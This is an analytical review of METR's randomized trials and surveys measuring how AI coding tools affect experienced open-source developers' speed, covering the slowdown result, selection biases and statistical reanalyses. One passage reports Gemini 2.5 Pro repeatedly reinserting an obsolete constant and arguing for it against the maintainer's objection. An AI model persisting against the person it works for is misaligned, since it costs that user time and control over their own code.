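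Becker and colleagues then discarded recordings that showed forbidden AI use, were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. This left 84 hours of video in 74 recordings, 44 of which showed AI-allowed tasks.

With AI allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They instead wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it about 4%. They were also idle, with nothing happening on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of the time.

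These shares understate the time spent on each activity when AI was allowed, because those tasks took longer. A tenth of a 119-minute task is about 12 minutes, compared with 10 for a 100-minute task. Adjusting for this, Newman concludes that testing, debugging and routine file management took about as many minutes in both conditions. AI saved some time on writing code and on research, but prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than AI saved.

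The recordings are a poor guide to the size of each effect. Reviewers started with the shortest ones to label as many as possible, and the researchers told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. Developers also often didn't record the small changes they made after a review. The labels show how people spent their time but not why. A developer who stares at a still screen may be thinking about the problem or may have lost track of it while the agent was working.

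### What the authors did not claim

Becker and colleagues expected readers to generalize too far, so their paper includes a table of claims that the trial does not support, such as the claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers. The participants worked on unusually large, old projects that they knew unusually well, and the researchers describe their results as compatible with substantial gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Becker believes that AI helped him in his own work on smaller projects, where he started with less expertise.

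In the same table, Becker and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about other kinds of work, future models or people much more practised with AI. Even with the models of early 2025, better prompts or additional training on a particular project might have produced a gain. They had preliminary evidence that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution for some of the projects, although it tended to leave out required tests and documentation. They thought a speedup in this setting might come soon. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but it could not establish from its repeat of the trial how much more.

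The trial found that AI slowed the developers on average, but not necessarily on every task. Each task was timed either with AI or without it, so researchers can estimate the average effect but not how often AI helped. Lijo calculated that, given the data, AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. AI could have helped on most tasks and still caused an average slowdown if the losses on the rest were large enough.

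In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) explains that it considered leading with the developers' overestimate instead of the slowdown. The evidence for the overestimate is stronger, because a belief that AI saved 20% would have been wrong even if AI had made no difference. METR also expected this finding to apply more widely. But it was confident that the slowdown was real in this setting and thought playing it down would be misleading, especially if its own researchers were too optimistic about AI. It therefore put the slowdown in the title of its main chart and added details about the developers, the projects and the date of the tools, so that people who saw only the chart would know where the result came from. The paper also examines 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, including several ways the experiment itself might have caused it.

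## Explanations and criticisms of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues tested the 21 possible causes of the slowdown with surveys, interviews and screen recordings, and by comparing the slowdown across groups of tasks and developers.

| Evidence | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| In favour (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
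| Mixed, unclear or none (10) | Overuse of AI because of the trial; unrepresentative tasks; doing more work per task with AI; the order of the tasks; which developers joined; trading speed for ease; poor first versions of pull requests; lack of skill with AI tools; waiting for AI; failure to get the best out of the models |
| Against (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; abandoned tasks; the choice of time measure; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

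This sorting depends more on judgment than on statistical tests. The trial had barely enough tasks to distinguish the overall effect from zero, and far too few to compare subgroups reliably. Checking 21 possible causes also raises the risk of false positives. If none of them mattered and each had an independent 5% chance of looking significant, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did. Becker and colleagues call their evidence on causes speculative.

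The researchers have stronger evidence against the six causes they consider unlikely, because the slowdown persisted when they changed the analysis. It was 24% among developers who used similar editors in both conditions, and 21% among those who finished every task they had committed to. Some pull requests had not gone through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers also assumed, as a test, that one condition would need an hour of corrections and the other none. The slowdown was then 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the extra hour.

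### Expert developers and unreliable output

Over-optimism can explain why people keep using a slow tool, though not why the tool is slow. Quentin Anthony, who took part as a contributor to the AI project GPT-NeoX, described how this happens in an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement. When a model finishes a tedious job in ten seconds, the developer enjoys it so much that they try the model on harder jobs. After half an hour without a usable result, they may spend another half hour prompting because they don't want to write off the time. Anthony advises giving up after about ten minutes.

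The developers' expertise limited how much AI could help them. Before random assignment, they rated their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5, although these ratings cover only the later half of the tasks. A second rating, of how much documentation a task would require, appears to show the same pattern, but it adds little evidence because the paper describes its scale inconsistently.

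The developers' comments fit this pattern. One had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as when a programmer saves a change) and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said an agent had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code.

The evidence that large, complex projects contributed to the slowdown is weaker and consists mostly of developers' comments. One developer reported that AI introduced as many errors as it fixed while reorganizing a large piece of code. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines, but ten of the 14 had fewer than a million, and the largest, stdlib, had about eight million.

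The effect of complexity is hard to separate from the effect of unwritten knowledge. One developer found it very hard to give the model context such as the fact that a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The maintainer of jsdom found that AI-written tests ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files. In one exchange, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant that newer web standards no longer use, and it produced arguments for keeping it when the maintainer objected.

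Unreliable AI output is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggested changes, according to Cursor's records. In the survey after the trial, all said they had needed to modify AI-written code, 75% said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often made major changes to it.

A tool with a low acceptance rate can still save time overall if one good result saves more time than several bad ones waste. Suppose each attempt takes five minutes to prompt, wait for and check, and the developer keeps trying until a result is acceptable. At a 44% acceptance rate, the developer needs 2.3 attempts on average, or about 11 minutes, plus any cleanup time. AI then saves time only on code that would take longer than that to write by hand. A newcomer to a project might need an hour for a change that its maintainer can make in ten minutes, so the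 same tool could help the newcomer and slow down the maintainer.

### Inexperience with Cursor

More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. Willison (2025) suggested that AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial had mainly measured people who had just started learning. The only developer who had reported more than 50 hours with Cursor worked faster with AI.

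The evidence that AI speeds up developers with more Cursor experience has since weakened. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the most experienced group reduces that group's speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

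The other data also give little support to the idea that the developers lacked basic skills. Those who had used Cursor before the trial had a similar slowdown to those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The slowdown was also similar when Becker and colleagues excluded each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks. But by the published counts, this exclusion leaves only 29 AI-allowed tasks from nine developers, so it's a weak test.

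Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found gains among people who had no more experience with their tools than METR's developers had. So inexperience alone can't explain why METR's result was different. Rush also pointed out that more than 90% of the developers had already used language models, and that outside reviewers had regarded prompting as the skill that mattered. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to coding agents, agreed that the tools were easy to learn and that METR's short training was enough.

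Rush conceded that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test. Recruiting heavy AI users would create another problem, because they may have become worse at programming without AI. Suppose a task takes someone 80 minutes with or without AI. If years of relying on AI raise the time without it to 100 minutes, a trial will show a 20% saving even though the person still takes 80 minutes with AI. Rush considers it hard to say whether 80 or 100 minutes is the right baseline.

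### Overuse, extra work and ease

The developers knew that METR was studying AI, which may have encouraged them to use it more than they normally would. Several said they sometimes did this and that it wasted time. If they did it often, AI would have slowed them down less in their ordinary work.

Becker and colleagues asked the developers afterward whether they had used AI normally, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The paper's summary table reports a similar slowdown for normal use and overuse, but a chart caption reports a greater slowdown for those who experimented or used AI as much as possible. Each group had too few developers to determine whether the slowdown differed. Anthony said he had used AI about as much as usual.

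AI may also have encouraged developers to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length when AI was allowed, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.16). But the extra code may just be wordier, and developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others. There is no sign that the extra time led to fewer corrections. In Lijo's reanalysis, AI-allowed tasks needed five more minutes of work after review, with an interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more.

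Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, which suggests they benefited from it. One described AI-assisted work as less effort, while another noticed no difference. Anthony thinks people overestimate the speedup because they remember the pleasure of working through a bug with an AI more clearly than the time it took.

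Completion time doesn't measure the benefits of easier work. A developer who finishes the day less tired might do more the next day or be willing to take on a dull job. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Rush as saying that time savings are only one aspect of productivity and that the trial does not fully explain why the developers misjudged their speed. Continued use of Cursor is therefore compatible with a real slowdown, but it doesn't show whether the developers knowingly traded speed for ease or still believed they were faster.

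### When one task affects another

The usual analysis of a randomized trial assumes that the condition assigned to one task does not affect how long other tasks take. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, and statisticians call a violation interference. The assumption is reasonable when one patient gets a drug and a stranger gets a placebo, but harder to accept when the same person does about 15 tasks in the same project.

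Suppose a developer has two tasks in the same part of a project. If the developer does the first by hand, they learn how the code works, and the second takes 60 minutes without AI or 50 with it. If AI does most of the first task, the developer learns less, and the second takes 90 minutes without AI or 70 with it. Because the trial assigned AI by coin flip, both cases would be equally common, and the second task would average 75 minutes without AI and 60 with it, a saving of 20%. But the second task would take 70 minutes for someone who always used AI and 60 for someone who never used it, so full adoption would make it take 17% longer.

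Randomization still allows a fair estimate of how AI affects one task when developers are randomly allowed or forbidden to use it on their other tasks. It doesn't measure the effect of switching to AI for everything, which interference could make better or worse than the trial's result. Developers who use AI all the time might learn less about their code, as in the example, or might develop habits that make the tools more useful.

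The order of the tasks could have biased even the narrower comparison. Developers chose the order after learning which tasks allowed AI. If they did the AI-disallowed tasks while fresh and the AI-allowed tasks when tired, the measured slowdown would overstate the effect of AI. No developer told METR that they did this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out because they didn't see the developers' whole working days.

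Tasks by the same developer may also resemble each other in ways the forecasts don't capture, which makes the confidence interval less certain. Critics of the regression asked for the raw data so that others could try different methods, and METR has released it. Lijo used it to reproduce the 19% estimate exactly, then recalculated the estimate 16 times, leaving out a different developer each time. The variation among these results gives a 95% interval of −0.2% to +41.6%. In Lijo's simulations of trials with 16 workers, intervals of this kind contained the true effect 95% of the time, compared with 88% for a method that treated tasks as independent.

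The evidence that AI slowed the developers at all is therefore slightly weaker than METR's own interval suggests, but the 20% time saving the developers believed in is still far outside the range.

### One trial among many possible trials

METR's confidence interval doesn't cover the differences that would arise with other developers, projects or procedures. A reanalysis published after the trial tries to include them by treating METR's trial as one of many that researchers might have run. Its model has three parts:

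observed effect = average effect across trials + effect of this setting + chance error

The model uses the logarithm of time, and on this scale METR observed an effect of 0.174 with a standard error of 0.08. The "effect of this setting" is the amount by which the true effect in METR's trial differs from the average. One trial isn't enough to estimate how large such differences usually are, so the reanalysis uses 276 collections of trials from medicine and six from economics. The typical standard deviation between trials was about 0.22 in the medical collections and about 0.31 in the economics ones.

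A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the true effects of different trials have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their average. METR's trial could then be some way from the average, and another trial could be some way from it in the opposite direction. Including the chance error in METR's estimate, the standard deviation of the difference between the two is:

√(0.08² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.43

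The 95% range for the true effect in the other trial is 0.174 plus or minus 0.85 on a log scale, or from a 49% reduction in time to a 177% increase.

The full model also allows for uncertainty about how much trials vary. The version based on the medical trials gives the narrowest 95% range for the effect in another trial, from −50% to +143%. The wider of the two versions based on economics gives a range from −71% to +351%. Across all versions, the probability that AI causes a slowdown on average is between 66% and 79%.

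These ranges are a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to other programmers, but most of their width comes from data on trials of medicines and economic policies. Nobody knows whether trials of AI tools vary as much as those trials do, and the economics data come from only 33 studies. Large variation is believable, though, because earlier AI trials included estimated time savings of 21% and 56%. For METR's own setting, the reanalysis leaves the interval for the slowdown almost unchanged, at about 2% to 39%.

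### Passing tests and passing review

The slowdown also seemed hard to reconcile with the models' scores on coding benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without human help. This benchmark takes real problems from open-source projects and checks solutions with automatic tests. Models that can do this might be expected to save developers a lot of time.

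METR (2026) investigated whether project maintainers would accept these solutions. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and judged whether each was good enough to merge, meaning to add to the project's main code. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR estimated that they would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests.

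Maintainers don't always agree on whether to accept a change. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the share of all problems for which a model produced an acceptable change was still on average 24 percentage points below its benchmark score.

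Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem despite passing the tests. OpenAI notes that benchmark tests can also be too strict, because a test written to check one particular solution may reject a different valid one. METR had maintainers review 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

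A developer can lose time even with a model that often passes benchmark tests. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes by hand, the model's code passes the tests half the time, and maintainers would merge half of the passing code. One attempt then has a 25% chance of finishing the job. If the developer has to start again after every failure, trying the AI first saves time on average only if prompting it and checking its work takes less than 25 minutes. If all the passing code were usable, the limit would be 50 minutes. A 30-minute attempt would therefore lose five minutes on average, even though it would save 20 if passing the tests were enough.

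In practice, a developer can often repair a failed attempt, which makes AI more useful than in this example. The models in METR's review also had only one try, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The review makes the slowdown less puzzling, but it did not measure how long developers would take to get the AI's code ready to merge.

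### The setting and the date

The trial covered a narrower range of work than "experienced developers" suggests. METR asked participants to break large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and one participant said the tasks came from the small end of their normal work. Another left out large, open-ended tasks, as well as those that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore not apply to the work on which these developers valued AI most.

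The tools of the time also limited how people could work. Cursor had made its agent the default mode only in February 2025, and Anthropic released the first preview of its coding agent Claude Code a few days later. The jsdom maintainer used Cursor's agent on one task at a time and had to keep correcting it. A few months later, the maintainer thought it would be better to write detailed instructions for all nine AI-allowed tasks and have agents work on them in parallel. An agent stuck on one task would then waste little of the maintainer's time, because the maintainer could review the other agents' work in the meantime.

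The trial did not test this way of working, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about developers who adopted it. The figure remains a credible estimate for experts using early-2025 tools on small tasks in projects they knew well. By late 2026, the models and how developers used them had changed too much for it to estimate AI's current effect, even for the same people on the same projects.

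## The repeat trial and its selection problem

In August 2025, METR started a second trial to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the result. It kept the basic design but recruited more developers. The 57 participants, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Six months later, METR (2026) published the results but warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, mainly because a growing number of developers did not want to work without AI.

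The participants had a median of ten years' experience. The 47 newcomers came from a wider range of projects than the original group, including smaller and newer ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Meanwhile, more open-source developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work on a task while the developer does something else.

### The two estimates

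METR reported separate results for the returning developers and the newcomers.

| Group | Change in completion time | 95% interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the new intervals include zero. Based on the published intervals, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about a third of the time if AI helped both equally.

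The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. If AI's effect had stayed the same, a gap as large as the one between +19% and −18% would arise only about 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the two trials as independent, and only ten of the original 16 developers returned. AI may have slowed those ten less than the others in the first trial. Better tools are the most obvious explanation for the improvement, but the developers' pay and habits had also changed.

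### Developers who stayed away

METR had more trouble recruiting developers and keeping them in the study. More of them said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help update the evidence and liking AI too much to give it up.

Developers who expect AI to help them most have the most reason to decline a trial that randomly decides whether they can use it. Suppose 100 developers have equal workloads, and AI cuts working time by 50% for 30 of them and by 10% for the other 70. The average saving is 22%. If 20 of the 30 who benefit most decline to take part, the average among the remaining developers is only 15%. The trial then provides the least evidence about the heaviest users of AI, who METR thinks may be the people of most interest.

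Lower pay probably made the selection problem worse. A developer who spends 18 extra hours on a task because AI is forbidden also earns 18 extra hours' pay. That may be fair compensation at $150 an hour, but many experienced programmers could earn more elsewhere than the reduced rate of $50 an hour. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the increased selection and that the pay cut contributed. METR cut pay while the tools were improving, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

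### Tasks kept off the list

Developers who took part could still avoid working without AI by choosing which tasks to submit. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of them said they were leaving out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In the Latent Space podcast interview *METR’s Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals, Threat Models* (2026), Becker said that developers in early 2025 had basically been giving METR all of their tasks. That is a slight exaggeration, since at least one participant in the first trial had held back daunting tasks, but the selection problem seems to have been much smaller then.

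A simple example shows how withheld tasks distort the result. Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. If the developers submit everything, the tasks take 100 hours without AI and 80 with it, a change of −20%. If they withhold half of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, 80 tasks remain. These take 80 hours without AI and 70 with it, so the trial shows a change of −12.5%. (A regression on logarithms, which METR used in the first trial, would show −16% instead of −24%.)

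Collecting more tasks in the same way would make the estimate of −12.5% more precise but no less biased. The measured benefit can even shrink as AI improves. Suppose a new model cuts the time on the 40 suitable tasks by 90%, so that the true change in time across all 100 tasks is −36%. The developers find it so unpleasant to do these tasks by hand that they withhold 35 of the 40. The remaining 65 tasks take 65 hours without AI and 60.5 hours with it, a change of about −7%. Someone who compared this trial with the previous one would conclude that AI had become less useful. METR expects selection to become more severe as models improve, which makes this design a poor way to track progress.

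### Unfinished tasks and unequal work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. Unlike leaving a task off the list, this happens after random assignment, so it makes the finished tasks in the two conditions less comparable.

Suppose developers forecast that each of ten tasks will take an hour without AI. Eight would, but the other two run into trouble and would take four hours each, for an average of 1.6 hours. AI cuts the time on every task by 20%, so the average with AI is 1.28 hours. If developers finish all the tasks when AI is allowed but abandon the two troublesome ones when it is forbidden, the average for completed tasks without AI is one hour. AI then appears to make tasks take 28% longer, although it shortened every one. Adjusting for the forecasts does not help,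 since all the tasks had the same forecast.

Some developers also told METR that code quality, documentation, or testing on the same task would differ depending on whether they could use AI. Writing extra tests when using AI would make AI look slower than it is, and accepting lower standards would make it look faster. METR considered unfinished tasks and these differences in quality less serious than the selection of developers and tasks.

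### Timing several agents at once

Some developers in the repeat trial started an agent on one task and worked on something unrelated while they waited. They told METR that they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

How developers record their time can reverse the result. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour, and each agent finishes a task that would have taken 45 minutes by hand. Without AI, the three tasks would have taken 135 minutes. If the developer records an hour for each task, the total is 180 minutes, and AI appears to have increased the time by 33%. If the developer divides the hour among the tasks, the total is 60 minutes, and AI appears to have reduced the time by 56%.

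Counting the hour once better measures how much the developer got done. METR (2026) did this in a later study of its own staff's coding transcripts, dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window once, however many agents a person was using. This gives a reasonable total for the day, but not the separate time for each task that a trial needs if it randomizes individual tasks.

The trial's rules may also have limited the benefit of agents. If AI is randomly forbidden on half of the tasks, a developer has fewer tasks to run in parallel, and a method designed around one task at a time may miss much of the gain from parallel work. METR therefore suggested that future trials let people work on several tasks at once or give them larger tasks that they can divide among agents. It was less sure that running more agents makes people proportionately more productive, because the extra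 tasks may be less valuable.

### Whether the missing work would have gone faster

METR judged that the time saving it measured was probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, mainly because the missing people and tasks were those with the highest expected gains.

This argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will help with most, even if they misjudge by how much. In the first trial, developers were wrong about the average effect by 39 percentage points, yet AI did relatively well on the tasks where they expected it to help most. If that was still true in the repeat, withholding such tasks would lower the measured benefit even if the developers' expectations were far too high. Withholding them would cause no bias if those expectations were unrelated to AI's real effect.

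A reanalysis of METR's public data by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, provides some evidence on this point. It estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, as one would expect if the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

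However, the difference is weak evidence. TFD did not calculate how likely it was to arise by chance, and chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference. An earlier attempt that used the forecast savings directly had produced odd results. Also, only tasks that would take more than an hour without AI can have a forecast saving of an hour, so the comparison may partly reflect task length.

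TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a statistical model that pulled the estimates toward the average so that a handful of tasks would not sway them too much. The average estimated reduction in time was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. Estimates from the two analyses range from about 5% to 25%. That is enough variation for selection to matter, although the estimate for any one developer is very uncertain.

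To gauge roughly how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that they resembled the ones in the data with the largest gains. The estimated time saving then rose from 6% to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, and stressed that no calculation could correct for people and tasks with no data. Assuming that half the tasks were missing also goes beyond what METR found. The survey's figure of 30% to 50% was the share of developers who had withheld any tasks, so it would include a developer who withheld one task in 20. METR thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

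Even a minority of tasks can change the overall saving a lot if AI helps enough with them. Suppose AI saves 6% of the time on the submitted tasks, and the withheld tasks would take 30% of the total hours without AI. If AI halves the time on the withheld tasks, the overall saving is 19%. If it cuts their time by 90%, as the developer with the 20-hour jobs expected, the saving is 31%. If the developers were mistaken and AI makes no difference to the withheld tasks, the saving is 4%. The trial's data are compatible with all three figures.

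### Biases in the other direction

Several of the trial's other problems could have made AI look more useful than it was. A developer who records only the time spent writing prompts, and not the time spent checking on the agent, will report too little time for an AI-allowed task. Someone who does an AI-disallowed task while agents work on other jobs may keep stopping to check on them, which makes the work without AI seem slower. The abandoned tasks could also have exaggerated AI's benefit if developers gave up on dull jobs they would have finished quickly by hand.

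Developers also told METR that they attempted different tasks when they had agents, favouring those that agents do well. This biases the result in the opposite direction to withholding, because it brings into the trial tasks with large time savings that the developer might never have done before AI. Becker told Latent Space that he had side projects he couldn't have done without AI, so in one sense his speedup on them was infinite. But he had never bothered to learn the skills for them, which suggested that they weren't worth much to him.

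METR (2026) illustrates the problem, in a note on task substitution, with an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day. AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests but does not speed up the documents. The old workload would now take six hours, a 33% gain in speed. If the engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests, the new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a 50% gain. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the engineer's work is between 33% and 50%, so the speedup on the new workload overstates it.

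METR saw little sign that developers in the first trial had changed their tasks because of AI. But in its report on the May survey, it said the tasks in both trials plausibly fell somewhere between the work people would choose without AI and the work they would choose with it. The repeat trial's estimate may therefore understate the time saved on all the work developers now do and overstate how much more valuable that work has become.

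Nobody has measured the size of these opposing biases. METR's judgment that the estimate is a lower bound is reasonable, because participants often directly described the selection of tasks and developers, and those effects probably outweigh the others. But "lower bound" refers only to the likely direction of the bias. The estimate could still exceed the true saving by chance, and both intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

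### Misreadings of the −18%

METR did not claim that its new research had found an 18% productivity boost, although posts circulating by April 2026 reported that finding. Bowley (2026) pointed this out in *METR’s developer productivity research*, adding that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result. The 18% estimate applies to only ten of the 57 developers, and its interval includes zero. The estimate for the other 47 is 4%. The likely bias also doesn't justify changing the claim to "at least 18%".

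METR based its belief that AI was helping developers more than before on conversations with participants, and in its February post it called the trial's data only very weak evidence of how much things had changed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of several months' work, puts the result more strongly, saying the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration" before it explains that the method had become unreliable. A reader who saw only the first statement could easily overestimate the strength of the trial's evidence.

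Bowley's claim that developers "won't work without" AI goes too far in the other direction, since 57 of them agreed to work without it on some of their tasks. He also doubts that anyone could now design an effective controlled experiment. METR was less pessimistic and planned to try shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, as well as trials in which the researchers set the tasks.

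Some readers have made the opposite mistake and taken the repeat as confirmation of the slowdown. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, write that the repeat left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". They appear to have confused the signs. Their table gives the first trial's slowdown as −19%, meaning a loss of productivity, and the repeat's result as −18%, which is METR's figure for the change in completion time and means that developers finished faster. The mistake is easier to make because METR describes the result as "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown.

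The sign also matters for how Michels and colleagues explain the disagreement among studies of AI coding tools. They conjecture that AI brings gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or turn into losses on mature codebases. With the sign corrected, the repeat trial does not support this. The returning developers, whom METR had recruited from large, mature projects, saved more time than the newcomers, whose projects included smaller and newer ones. That difference could easily be chance, and METR did not randomly assign people to projects, so the conjecture may still be right.

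## Surveys, transcripts and output counts

During 2026, researchers relied more on evidence that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. They asked people how much AI helped, examined transcripts of their work with coding agents, and counted the code and software they produced. Without random assignment, researchers needed another way to estimate what people would have done without AI. Survey respondents have to imagine this, a judge can estimate it from a transcript, and studies that count output compare people with their own past or with others who adopted AI later.

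### Asking about speed and value

For its May 2026 survey, METR collected answers from 349 technical workers between February and April, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about how much faster AI made their work and three about value uplift. For those three, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI would be needed to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

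METR had expected the estimates for speed (a median of 3x) to exceed those for value (1.4x to 2x), because people take on extra tasks that AI has made quick. In one of its examples, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, though the website may hardly matter to the research.

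The answers to the three value questions differed noticeably, although they should have been more similar. Someone who would have produced half as much value without AI would need about two months to match one month of work with AI, so the "fraction" and "months" questions should both give 2x. The differences suggest that respondents were making rough guesses.

METR found its participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. About 70% of participants were paid, with an average payment of $200. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about AI more than most or hold unusual views on it. Respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains, so a sample with too many heavy users would raise the medians.

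METR also checked the seven people who had given answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that this is because they knew how much developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's help. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's.

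The survey used the same question for all three years. Respondents' median estimate of value uplift was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. A constant tendency to exaggerate would affect the trend less than the individual figures. But respondents were recalling 2025 a year later, and their opinion of current tools may have affected their memory. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

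METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritize surveys of managers or productivity researchers over surveys of the people doing the work. A vague question can make even an honest answer hard to use, a problem that Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out in a staff estimate Anthropic published.

### Estimating time from transcripts

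In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR tested a cheaper alternative to a trial. She collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions run by seven METR staff in January. One AI model summarized the agent's actions, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. Deng told the second model to ignore failed work, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents. She then divided its estimate by the time the person had spent.

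The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, including uncertainty from day-to-day variation. The person with the largest saving had a central estimate of 11.6x, and nobody else's exceeded 6.3x. That person typically ran more than two agents at once and used Claude Code for about 11 hours a day.

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. The judge's were typically within a factor of two or three, and most were too high. If the judge's estimate is double the true time, a real saving of 2x looks like 4x. The method can therefore help distinguish no saving from a 10x saving, but not 2x from 3x. When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, all their answers were lower than the method's central estimates.

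Deng regards the results as a soft upper bound on the staff's increase in productivity, for several reasons:

- People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. Someone who saves time by a factor of four during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, does 20 hours' worth of work in eight. That is 2.5x overall.
- The staff specialize in their tasks, so they would probably have needed less time without AI than the experienced engineer the judge imagines.
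- The judge assesses each session separately and may give credit for work that a later session undoes.
- Some of the work would never have happened without AI. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them fell into this category. They accounted for about 47% of the time that the eight would have taken by hand.

Deng's measure of time with AI probably also exaggerates the savings. She counted only ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message, so someone who spent half an hour reading the agent's code could appear to have spent no time on it. The bound is "soft" because people also use AI outside Claude Code and might save more time there, although Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

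### From faster coding to a faster job

Even a very large gain in coding speed can have a modest effect on a whole job. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of their time coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 3% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the same work takes 73% as long. The speed multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.73, or 1.37x. In general:

speed multiplier for the job = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ g)

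Here s is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is the speed multiplier for coding. If s were 30% and coding became instantaneous, the whole job would be only 1.43x faster, because the other 70% would take as long as before.

This formula requires the share of time before AI, and using the share afterwards gives a very different answer. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares the problem to measuring how people change their spending when prices fall. Code takes less time to write with AI, so people may write more of it. If the researcher still spends 30% of their time coding after getting AI, they produce ten times as much code. Without AI, this new workload would take 70% + 300% of the time, or 3.7 times as long. The same tool therefore speeds up the researcher's old workload by a factor of 1.37 and the new one by a factor of 3.7.

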